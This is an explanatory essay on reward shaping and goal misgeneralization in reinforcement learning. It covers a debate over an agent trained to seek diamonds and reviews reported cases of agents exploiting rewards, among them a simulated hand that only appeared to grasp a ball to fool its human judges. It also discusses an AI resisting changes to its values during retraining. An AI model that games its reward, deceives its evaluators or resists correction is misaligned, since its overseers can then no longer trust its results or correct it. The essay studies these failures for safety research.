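Wentworth thought most of the individual pieces were right, but he considered one flaw fatal, which was that the engineers would make mistakes. If they sometimes rewarded the robot for approaching a convincing fake, a shard for things that look like diamonds would fit the rewards better than a shard for diamonds. He listed his objections about the robot's relation to diamonds as "probably-smaller issues", but they bear most directly on what an approach reward teaches.

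Wentworth very strongly doubted that rewarding approach would teach a robot to acquire diamonds, especially with no other agents around. When nobody else can take a diamond, having it gains a robot little more than standing next to it. He added that the effect of the lotteries depends on how the engineers hand over the prize. If five diamonds drop at the robot's feet, it may learn only that being near five is better than being near two.

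He said that arguably no part of the training rewards the agent for causing more diamond to exist, so it might never consider making any. It might also come to dislike diamonds that are far away, which would turn it against large-scale production. He proposed replacing the approach reward with one for causing more diamond to exist, or for the total amount of diamond in the agent's environment.

Turner agreed that the training never directly rewards synthesis and said that engineers could add production tasks to the curriculum. But he expected the agent to produce diamonds anyway, because the acquisition shard is "grabby". He compared this expected behavior to his own liking for the idea of Dyson swarms, fleets of solar collectors around a star, which nobody has ever rewarded him for building.

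The comparison shows that an agent able to plan can come to want something it has never been rewarded for, but not which new things it will want. A coin collector might have every chance to mint new coins and not want to, or might even prefer that fewer existed.

Wanting to acquire diamonds leads more directly to producing them, since making a diamond is one way of getting it. But it gives the robot no reason to make diamonds it could never get, such as those that the lever in the test room makes inside a sealed vault. In Turner's story this limit may hardly matter, because the AI has taken over the world and can keep everything it makes.

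Whether the agent's desire has an upper limit matters more. A robot that wants to be close to at least one diamond has no reason to make another once it is holding one, whereas a robot that wants as many as possible nearby would fill the room with them. The lotteries are the only step in the story designed to teach the robot to want more diamonds, but they are equally consistent with wanting at least five and wanting as many as possible.

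### What a policy-gradient update credits

Turner's engineers use a policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. After a batch of attempts, the method changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave action aₜ when the agent observed oₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage Aₜ is the return after the action minus the agent's usual return from that situation, and α is a small step size. If the robot sees a diamond, steps towards it and does better than usual, the update makes the robot more likely to step forward when it sees something similar.

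Reward affects the update only through Aₜ, a single number for each step, and the formula has no term for why the robot stepped forward. Suppose one network's learned goal is nearness and another's is possession, but both choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every training situation. Any reward based only on their behaviour and surroundings will then be the same for both on average, so it can't favour one over the other.

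The tie-breaker is ∇ log π, which depends on what the network is already like. A minimal network shows how. Let it score a step towards the diamond as

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and take the step with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The x's are features that the network already computes, and they indicate how strongly it registers that the step will bring it near a diamond (x₁), lead to its having one (x₂) or cause a new one to exist (x₃). After a successful step, each weight changes by αA(1 − p)xᵢ, so it grows in proportion to how active its feature was.

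Suppose seeing a diamond sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5. Walking doesn't create diamonds, so x₃ is 0. If all the weights start at zero, w₁ stays twice as large as w₂, and w₃ stays at 0. When the robot steps forward 98% of the time, z is 4 and the weights are 3.2, 1.6 and 0.

In the test room with the loose diamond and the lever, this robot goes to the diamond 98% of the time because it gives the lever a score of zero. Once there, the robot is near the diamond whether or not it picks it up, so the two actions differ only in possession. If picking up the diamond sets x₂ to 1, the score rises by 1.6, and the robot picks it up about 83% of the time. The activations are invented, but the pattern supports Turner on acquisition and Wentworth on production. An approach reward can strengthen a desire to have diamonds if the network already associates approaching with having, but it doesn't directly support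 a desire to produce them, however long training lasts.

### Why reward may not become the goal

In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward will not be a trained agent's main motivation. In the policy-gradient formula, reward determines how much the weights change, but the policy need not observe or represent it. An agent learns to pursue reward itself only if it was thinking about reward when it acted successfully. Turner expects such thoughts to come late, after the agent has understood its own training, when the diamond shard is already strong. He therefore predicts a fairly weak reward shard.

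Quintin Pope argued in the same discussion that people don't usually end up pursuing activity in their brains' reward circuits, even if they are neuroscientists who know the circuits exist.

Wentworth defended the rule of thumb of assuming that the agent will end up optimizing whatever generated its reward, then asking how that differs from what you want. Turner had often criticized this rule, but Wentworth thought it made all his own objections much more obvious. Turner was willing to ask whether the engineers directly reward the behaviour they want, but not to ask what would happen if the agent maximized its reward function.

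Rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds may not teach it to produce them. The engineers never directly reward production, and an agent that did maximize the approach reward might need only one diamond, which it could approach repeatedly. The dispute over whether agents pursue reward therefore matters less here than the participants seemed to think.

### How long is "near" in the network's own terms?

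Turner's main answer to Wentworth's worry about mistakes was that the network already has the concept "diamond" when the rewards begin, but has no information about how the engineers assign them. Wentworth replied that having the concept "diamond" is different from having "approach diamond" or "produce diamond". The network has to assemble these from simpler concepts, rather like sentences in an internal language, and the length of each sentence is what matters.

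Turner replied that he had assumed this all along, but he disputed Wentworth's suggestion that a robot needs a concept of itself to approach something. He thought a representation of the nearby space would be enough.

One way to quantify the argument is to give each goal a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits. If nearness takes 6 bits, possession 8 and production 12, the probabilities are in the ratio 64 : 16 : 1, or about 79%, 20% and 1%. Training that supports all three goals equally leaves these probabilities unchanged. In Turner's set-up, production is even less likely, because approaching an existing diamond does nothing to produce one.

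But the lengths depend on what the network learned before the rewards began. If its recordings mostly showed people pocketing diamonds, "get the diamond" might be a single concept it already had, and "stand near it without taking it" would be the longer sentence. Swapping the lengths for nearness and possession gives possession 79% and nearness 20%. Nobody has measured these lengths, because nobody has built the network in Turner's story. If the argument from simplicity is right, approach rewards are unlikely to teach production, but the argument doesn't determine whether the agent learns nearness or possession.

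In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised a related doubt about whether the goal people want to teach is simpler than similar goals they don't want. In his example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, but he expects an AI to learn the second rule first because it is directly connected to how people react. If so, stopping training early would not help, since the agent would be learning the wrong goal from the first update. By the same reasoning, a robot should learn to want to be near a diamond before it learns to want diamonds to exist, because its camera shows how near a diamond is at every step, while it has to infer whether one exists in a closed vault.

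Nearness has a different weakness. Turner asks what would happen to an AI that believes it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on a server farm. "Near" would have no obvious meaning for it, and "have" might be unclear as well. But the number of diamonds in the world would be the same wherever the AI was.

### One shard or several?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, criticized Turner's plan in the same month. He thought that a robot trained only to reach diamonds would never learn to think well. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but would also reward goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even if the robot acquired a diamond-related goal, he expected that goal to include a desire for glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, and "proximity to diamond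 rather than presence of diamond".

Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". If the agent has one shard for being near diamonds and another for producing them, it will still produce some.

Their disagreement depends partly on how strongly training favours the shard that best fits the rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1,000 approach rewards and is holding the diamond in all but ten cases. Nearness accounts for all 1,000 rewards and possession for 990. If shards gain strength in proportion to the rewards they account for, the nearness and possession shards end up almost equally strong. Wentworth expected a shard's advantage to grow exponentially with the amount of information it predicts correctly. If each of the ten exceptions doubles the strength of the nearness shard relative to the possession shard, it ends up 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as strong.

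The policy-gradient formula doesn't settle this. In the minimal network above, strength adds up and the weaker feature keeps its share. In a network with several layers, a pathway's strength is the product of several weights, and each weight grows faster when the others are large. A pathway with a small lead can therefore pull far ahead. Another commenter suspected that very large networks strengthen every hypothesis that fits, which would preserve a mixture. Wentworth later said that his case did not depend on exponential growth. Long training on varied data might be enough to eliminate the shards that fit less well.

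Turner thought variety helped because the more shards there are, the better the chance that at least one matches what the designer wanted. Wentworth had already argued, in reply to Pope, who also expected a mixture of shards, that imperfect shards would probably fail together, because what breaks one is likely to break others. Wentworth's argument seems right when the designer wants diamonds to exist. Shards for acquiring, being near and seeing diamonds all concern the agent's own relation to them. None gives the agent a reason to fill a sealed vault with diamonds, so having all three protects the designer no better than having one.

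Soares also doubted that the diamond shards would survive once the AI began to reflect on its values. He thought the result would depend on the details of how the AI resolved its internal conflicts. Turner replied that an agent that chose mainly by how many diamonds would result would reject any change to its values that led to fewer. This is a good argument for an agent that already values diamonds wherever they are, but an agent that mainly wants to be near them would use the same reasoning to preserve that goal instead.

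### Would the agent dislike distant diamonds?

Whether distant diamonds count against an agent depends on how its goal combines several distances. Suppose there is a diamond two steps away, and then another appears 100 steps away:

| Score at each step | Before | After | Effect of the distant diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to the nearest diamond | −2 | −2 | None |
| Minus the average distance to all diamonds | −2 | −51 | Much worse |
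| Number of diamonds within three steps | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sum of 1/(1 + distance) over all diamonds | 0.33 | 0.34 | Slightly better |

Wentworth's worry is justified if the agent's goal is to minimize its average distance to diamonds. The agent could improve its score from −51 to −2 by destroying the distant diamond. Making diamonds close by would not help for long, because diamonds take up space. Even if the agent packed them around itself in a ball, eight times as many diamonds would double the average distance, so it would score best with only one diamond, held in its gripper.

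An agent may still learn that formula even if the designer avoids writing it. When a training scene contains only one diamond, the distance to the nearest diamond equals the average distance to all diamonds, so the rewards fit both goals equally well, whichever formula the designer used.

The robot is nevertheless unlikely to learn the average. To compute it, the robot would have to keep track of every diamond it knows about, including those it can't see. The rule Turner expects, "if diamond nearby, then approach", uses only local information. A plain reward for approaching might even make distant diamonds attractive, since walking to one 100 steps away earns 100 more bonuses. Indifference therefore seems much more likely than dislike, although an indifferent agent has no reason to put diamonds in the vault.

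### Whether the training continues

The policy-gradient argument concerns situations where the candidate goals call for the same actions. A long enough training run will include situations where the goals call for different actions, and the outcome then depends on whether the agent is still learning. Byrnes considers an actor-critic agent that plans by asking its critic how good each plan would be. The critic's estimates act as the agent's desires, and each reward corrects them. Byrnes argues that if the corrections continue, the desires come to match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the corrections stop, the desires depend on what the agent learned first, and possibly on the random numbers used at the start of training.

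Suppose the diamond robot first learns to want both to be near diamonds and to have them. If the engineers keep rewarding only approach, the robot will sometimes pick up a diamond and get no more reward than it gets for being near one. The critic will gradually learn to assign no extra value to holding diamonds, and the robot's desire to have them will fade. Stopping training early would preserve that desire, along with whatever else the robot had learned by then.

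Turner's story relies on the agent to stop the process itself. Once the AI understands its training, it avoids experiences that would make it care less about diamonds. Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He points out that such avoidance is good or bad for the programmer depending on which desires the AI is protecting. A robot that had already settled on being near diamonds might resist the production tasks that Turner suggested adding to the curriculum, so engineers who want an agent that makes diamonds would have to introduce those tasks early.

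### What paying for existence would teach

Wentworth's remedy comes in two versions. Paying the agent for causing more diamond to exist is an event reward, and paying for the total amount is a state reward:

| What happens | Event reward: 1 per diamond the robot makes | State reward: 1 per step for each diamond in existence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot makes a diamond | 1, once | 1 at every later step |
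| Somebody else makes a diamond | 0 | 1 at every later step |
| The robot stops somebody crushing a diamond | 0 | Keeps 1 at every later step |

Under the event reward, a robot that protects a diamond does no better than usual, so the advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce protection. The robot may learn to value creating diamonds itself, and it can collect reward from the create-and-destroy cycles described earlier. Under the state reward, protecting a diamond has the same advantage as making one, so the reward teaches something much closer to wanting diamonds to exist.

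The state reward is harder to learn from than the event reward. With 1,000 diamonds already in the world and γ = 0.99, the robot's return is 100,000 if it does nothing. Making one more diamond raises it by 100, or 0.1%, so a 1% error in the critic's estimate is ten times as large as the benefit. The event reward doesn't have this large baseline, since the robot gets 1 for making a diamond and 0 otherwise. With either reward, the robot learns nothing about production until it makes its first diamond. If it seldom does so by chance, the designer still needs some reward for partial progress.

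Rewarding the robot for diamonds also requires a way to count them. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an animal whose brain penalizes it for seeing a large spider. The penalty may at first make it avoid spiders that it believes are nearby but can't see. But if the penalty stops when it closes its eyes, further learning will teach it that unseen spiders are harmless. Counting diamonds with a camera creates the same problem with a reward instead of a penalty, because the robot can learn to keep diamonds in front of the camera and treat those in a closed drawer as worthless. Byrnes thinks that human brains deal with this through learned predictors that trigger real rewards and penalties in response to thoughts, so that believing a spider is nearby remains unpleasant even when it is out of sight. A comparable reward for diamonds would have to depend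 on what the robot believes is in the drawer.

Even a reward based on a perfect count of diamonds might not teach the robot to care about their existence. Suppose the robot works a press that drops each new diamond in front of it, which in the minimal network sets the nearness feature to 1 and the production feature to 0.5. Training on a correct reward for existence then gives nearness a weight of 3.2 and production a weight of 1.6. In the test room, the robot scores walking to the loose diamond at 3.2 and pulling the lever that fills the vault at no more than 1.6, so it usually walks to the diamond. Wentworth's reward still gives production a weight above zero, which the approach reward could not do. To give production the larger weight, the engineers could have the press send some diamonds to a sealed vault during training, so that making them would not bring the robot nearer to any diamond.

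## Reported cases where agents exploited a shaped reward

Turner and Wentworth argued about a hypothetical robot, but since at least 1998 engineers have reported trained agents that collected the extra reward from shaping and neglected the task. These reports cover rewards for approaching, touching, holding and lifting an object.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal to help the agent learn to reach it. The agent learned to ride in a loop instead, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). It collected the reward whenever the loop took it towards the goal and lost nothing when the loop took it away.

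The bicycle agent earned a bonus for reducing its distance to the goal, and it rode in a loop instead of going there. An agent that wanted to be near the goal would have ridden to it, but on arrival this one would have had no distance left to reduce. If the looping shows that the agent wanted anything, it wanted to keep approaching the goal, which is different from wanting to be near it, have it or make it exist.

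Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move to the right or down earned a bonus of 1. At their discount factor of 0.99, moving right and left forever earns about 50 in discounted bonuses, while a direct route earns just over 30. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. This decline is good evidence that it was learning to exploit the bonus, because an agent that only lacked skill would have stayed bad or improved. Newer algorithms have the same weakness. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, described earlier, agents trained with a plain approach bonus moved in loops in almost every episode.

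Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a way to turn any bonus into a potential, which the agent learns alongside the task. With this method, the agent solved the grid. They believed the method left the optimal policy unchanged. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the proof of that claim and showed that bad advice could still lead the agent to a worse policy. Their method pushes the agent towards the designer's advice at first and gradually reduces the push to zero.

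### Touching a ball, hitting blocks and taking a key

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a similar failure in robot football. A team needs the ball to score, so the designers rewarded their robot for touching it. The robot stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly.

The designers cared about possession as a step towards scoring, but they rewarded contact. A player that keeps tapping the ball can collect that reward at every tap, while keeping the ball at its feet is one long touch. The robot also doesn't seem to have wanted just to be near the ball, since it could have stood beside it without tapping.

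Another agent steered a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, the designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went in circles and repeatedly hit the same blocks, which the game put back each time. When objects return by themselves, an agent can keep collecting a pick-up reward without ever dropping anything.

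In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores chambers and collects keys, diamonds and other items, an agent benefited from a key that reappeared. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, which would usually be a reason to add a shaping reward. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) instead recorded one human game and started the agent near the end of that game. Whenever the agent matched the human's score for the rest of the game in at least 20% of attempts, they moved the starting point further back, until the agent could play from the beginning.

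The finished agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. At one point, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used this to take a different route from the human's. Salimans and Chen had not known the game did this.

This case is much weaker evidence about shaping than the boat case, though the two are often listed together. The reward was the ordinary game score, which the researchers also wanted to raise, and they attribute the agent's higher score to the extra diamonds it picked up. A key helps the agent get further in the game, so taking a second one doesn't show that the agent wanted keys for their own sake.

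The agent's skill was also narrow. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. They found that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less, so some of the drop is unavoidable. But because the agent depends so heavily on undisturbed play, it may have learned a route through one game. If so, describing it as wanting keys or diamonds would add little.

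### The brick and the robot arm

The most informative case for possession comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another one. An attempt lasted 150 steps, and the arm could earn a reward at each of them:

| State of the arm and bricks | Reward per step |
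|---|---|
| The fingers are close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| The first brick is stacked on the second | 1 |

The second reward was for grasping, and it used the brick's height as a stand-in for possession. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be high enough to earn the reward only if the arm was holding it. During development, however, one version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm turned the brick over, which raised its underside, and got the grasping reward without holding anything.

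Another arm grasped the brick but wouldn't stack it, as if it had learned to value possession too much to let go. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Even with that gap, the arm would earn more by stacking under the rewards in the table. If it went without any reward for ten steps while it placed the brick, it would lose 2.5. Having the bricks stacked earns 0.75 more per step than holding one, so the arm would recover the loss within four steps. If those rewards were already in place, the arm was failing to maximize its reward, probably because it had rarely or never experienced the stacking reward.

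Their comparison of reward schemes supports this explanation. With a reward for stacking alone, the arm learned nothing useful. Adding the grasping reward taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reward for being close to the brick taught it to grasp much sooner, but it got no further. So the reward for nearness led the arm to hold the brick, which earned twice as much, rather than hover beside it. The arm learned the whole task only when the researchers also gave it a reward that rose smoothly as the held brick approached the other one.

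Popov and colleagues also trained arms without rewarding the intermediate steps. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of an arm that could already stack, so the new arm often began close to success. A reward for stacking alone was then enough for all the arms they trained to learn the task.

### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

Some designers let people judge an agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network, called a reward model, to the answers and trained the agent on the rewards it predicted. Because people can prefer a clip that shows partial progress, such a model can supply a shaping reward that nobody wrote down.

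OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot hand, trained from human feedback to grasp objects, instead stopped between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

The formula that links the reward model to people's choices explains how this could happen. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

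P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If one clip shows a real grasp, the other shows a hand in front of the ball, and the judges can't tell them apart, they choose each clip half the time. The reward model fits those choices best when it gives both clips the same reward. The agent then earns as much for appearing to hold the ball as for actually holding it, which is harder.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth and tell a real grasp from one that only looked real. The learning method stayed the same. If the judges now chose the real grasp nine times out of ten, the best-fitting reward would total about 2.2 more for it than for the false one. A camera used to count diamonds, like the one in the diamond debate, would need similar added information.

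### Creation, where the standard example is imaginary

The best-known example of an agent exploiting a reward by making something is a thought experiment, in which Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner dumps out its dirt so that it can collect it again. It also isn't quite an example of a reward for creation, because the machine is rewarded for removing dirt and makes more only so that it can remove it.

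The shortage of real cases is hard to interpret. Creation rewards may be harder to exploit, as the earlier comparison with approach bonuses suggested. But far fewer researchers have trained agents to make things than to reach, push and grasp, so a small number of failures would be unsurprising even if creation rewards failed just as often.

### The raccoon that would not let go

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. Animal trainers also reported one of the earliest cases in which an animal seemed to learn the wrong relation to an object.

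*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes an attempt to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a display about saving money. The Brelands first gave it food for picking up a coin, then introduced the box and gave it food only when it dropped the coin inside. The raccoon had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time although it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

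The first stage of shaping probably did not teach the raccoon to want to have coins, even though the Brelands rewarded it for picking one up before they asked it to let go. A habit left over from that stage should have faded once it stopped earning food, but the raccoon's habit of holding on to the coins grew stronger. The raccoon also rubbed and dipped the coins, which is what raccoons do with food, for instance to remove the shell of a crayfish.

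Other animals developed habits the Brelands had never rewarded. They taught chickens to peck plastic capsules off a slide, and about a fifth of the birds began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank started dropping them and pushing them about with their snouts. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards their species' natural ways of getting food.

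The raccoon and the pigs lost reward by misbehaving, unlike the bicycle and the boat, which gained it. The animals' behavior is therefore good evidence that a learner's existing tendencies can determine how it treats an object, but poor evidence that a reward for possession teaches possession. Turner's story also relies on existing tendencies, which the network learns from recordings of people before it receives any rewards. The comparison is limited because the animals' habits grew stronger even while losing them food, whereas a policy-gradient update tends to weaken an action that earns less reward than usual.

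### What case reports can show

We can't estimate from these reports how often shaping goes wrong, because they leave out the successes. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of agents exploiting their objectives, from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. Nobody compiled a matching list of shaped rewards that worked. Such a list would be long, since Jeon and colleagues observe that most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

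Several of the failures come from projects that succeeded, though later writers mostly remember the circling bicycle and the flipped brick. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they solved the bicycle problem. Popov and colleagues corrected their rewards, and their final arm stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

Accounts of these cases are not always accurate. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the bicycle's circles to a reward for balancing, which the agent could keep collecting without risking a turn towards the goal. If so, the case has nothing to do with nearness. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the circles to a reward for progress towards the goal, and their published paper is probably more reliable than teaching slides. *Specification gaming* gave the impression that the arm earned more the higher it raised the underside of the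 brick. One of its writers corrected this in a comment on the version posted on the forum LessWrong. The reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so the arm had no reason to attempt the harder task of placing the brick upside down on top of the other one. Salimans and Chen describe the returning key as a feature of the game, but the notes to the published code, *atari reset*, describe it as a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the game.

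Some of the cases rest on very few training runs. Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent their result was, because their agent took two weeks to train on 128 graphics processors. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports that some runs failed to learn the game at all. Nobody knows how many of the successful runs would have used the key that reappears.

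The bicycle, the football robot, the boat and the arm that flipped the brick all earned reward for what they did, and the hand did what its judges had rewarded. These are cases of reward misspecification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this diagnosis explicit with a set of small test environments. Each has a measure of what the designer wants, which the agent never sees. If that measure differs from the reward, a failure is a specification problem, and if the two agree, the agent has failed for some other reason.

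None of these reports settles which goal the agent had learned. To find out, someone would have to put the same agent, without further training, in a distinguishing level such as one of these:

| Agent | Change to its surroundings | What it might do | Goal this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | It starts next to the goal | Goes to the goal | Nearness |
| | | Rides away and comes back | Approaching |
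| Football robot | One ball is fixed to the ground nearby and a loose one lies further off | Goes to the loose ball and keeps it | Possession |
| | | Taps the fixed ball | Touching |
| Arm | The brick starts upside down | Picks it up | Possession |
| | | Leaves it alone | A raised underside |
| Hand | The camera moves, and the hand can detect where it is | Grasps the ball | Possession |
| | | Moves in front of the camera again | The appearance of possession |

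An agent's behavior might also fit neither goal. For example, the hand could return to its old position beside the ball, which would suggest that the agent had learned only to go to that position, and nothing about holding or appearances.

Researchers rarely run such tests on an agent that has exploited its reward. Popov and colleagues corrected the point from which they measured the brick's height, and OpenAI added the white lines. Both then trained agents that did the task, so they had no reason to test how the faulty agents would behave in a different room.

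## Experiments where the reward was right and the learned goal was wrong

Langosco and colleagues used correct rewards to train agents to play video games, then changed one thing about each game and watched where the agents went.

The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Each agent saw only the screen pixels and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

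| Game | What earns the reward | What stays the same in training | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere |
| Maze, first version | Reaching the cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese is anywhere |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | The line is yellow | There is a red line and a yellow gem |
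| Keys and Chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests |

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. When the coin was no longer at the right-hand end, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran there, usually ignoring the coin. It had kept its skill, but it had learned to pursue a place or a direction rather than any of the three relations to the coin.

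Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they got coins only by running into them by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so their agents may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

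Surprisingly small changes to the training levels reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and more random placement helped further. An agent that ignored the coin in that 2% of levels would have lost at most 0.2 from an average reward of 10, yet this small difference was enough to change what most agents learned. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

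### The actor ran past what the critic valued

A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the two shared the layers that process the picture, but they learned different things about CoinRun.

The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been seeking the position with the highest estimate, it would have stayed there or come back, but it continued right and went through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

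The critic therefore valued nearness to a wall instead of a coin, while the actor had learned to move right. A likely reason is that the critic has to estimate how soon the reward will come, and the wall is a good sign of that, while the actor only has to pick a button, and in most of these levels the best one is "right". The planning agent that Byrnes described, which acts on its critic's estimates, would presumably have stopped at the wall.

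The test has a limitation that also applies to diamonds. In training, the coin was next to the wall and reaching it ended the episode, so the actor could not learn what to do afterwards. Its behaviour beyond the wall depends on how the network generalizes to states it never encountered. Likewise, an agent trained to walk to a diamond, in episodes that end on arrival, gets no practice in staying beside it. Even if the designer meant to reward nearness, whether the agent stays, picks the diamond up or walks on also depends on how its network generalizes.

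### The corner where the cheese had been

In the first version of Maze, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to get near that corner. In the test, it went there and ignored cheese elsewhere.

This goal was harder to remove than the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. A possible explanation is that a CoinRun agent passes close to most coins anyway and only has to learn to swerve, while a mouse that heads for the corner may never come near cheese in another part of the maze. Heading for the corner first is also a good strategy when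 the cheese is always somewhere near it.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, reran this experiment with shorter training and found the same improvement as the region grew. They then tried to correct the agents without changing where the cheese could appear in training. They ran a partly trained agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, used the language model GPT-4 to pick the better of two routes, and fitted a reward model to its choices. This model replaced the game's own reward for the last third of training, which used the same mazes as before. The agents did better in the test for seven of the region sizes. They did no better with a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training, so a reward that favoured cheese over corners had little to correct.

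A mouse that runs to an empty corner may be pursuing a goal, or its behavior may have broken down. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing how probable the mouse's path is for an agent that seeks some square of the grid with how probable it is for a "device", which reacts by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the old position of the goal had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a probability of about 7%. The measure separates a wrong goal from lost skill in this simple case, but the researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

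### A wrong goal as a stage of training

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same kind of mistake throughout training. The mouse was in an open 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

When the cheese was placed randomly in 60% of episodes, the mouse typically went through three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. It stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time and left them abruptly. In some settings it skipped the middle stage, and when the cheese was always in the corner it never learned to seek it elsewhere.

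Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between return and simplicity. Take two policies, one simple and one that earns more. In their theory, a learner prefers the simple policy until the number of episodes it has seen, n, is large enough that

n / log n > Δλ / ΔG

Here Δλ is the difference in complexity between the policies, and ΔG is the difference in their average return. The researchers estimated the complexity of their networks in each stage from how sharply the return falls when the weights change slightly. Over 25 training runs, the estimates for the three stages averaged 28, 126 and 329. Switching from the corner to the cheese therefore raises complexity by about 203. If seeking the corner lowers the return by an average of 0.01 per episode, the switch should come at about 250,000 episodes according to the formula. If misplaced cheese is rarer and the loss is only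 0.001, the switch should come at about 3 million.

These numbers are invented, and the proof applies to an idealized Bayesian learner, not to the gradient method that trained the mice. But the estimated complexity jumped whenever the policy improved, as the theory predicts. If the theory also holds for gradient training, an agent trained on a few levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may still have the wrong goal because its designer stopped training too soon.

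### Colour, shape and the luck of the training run

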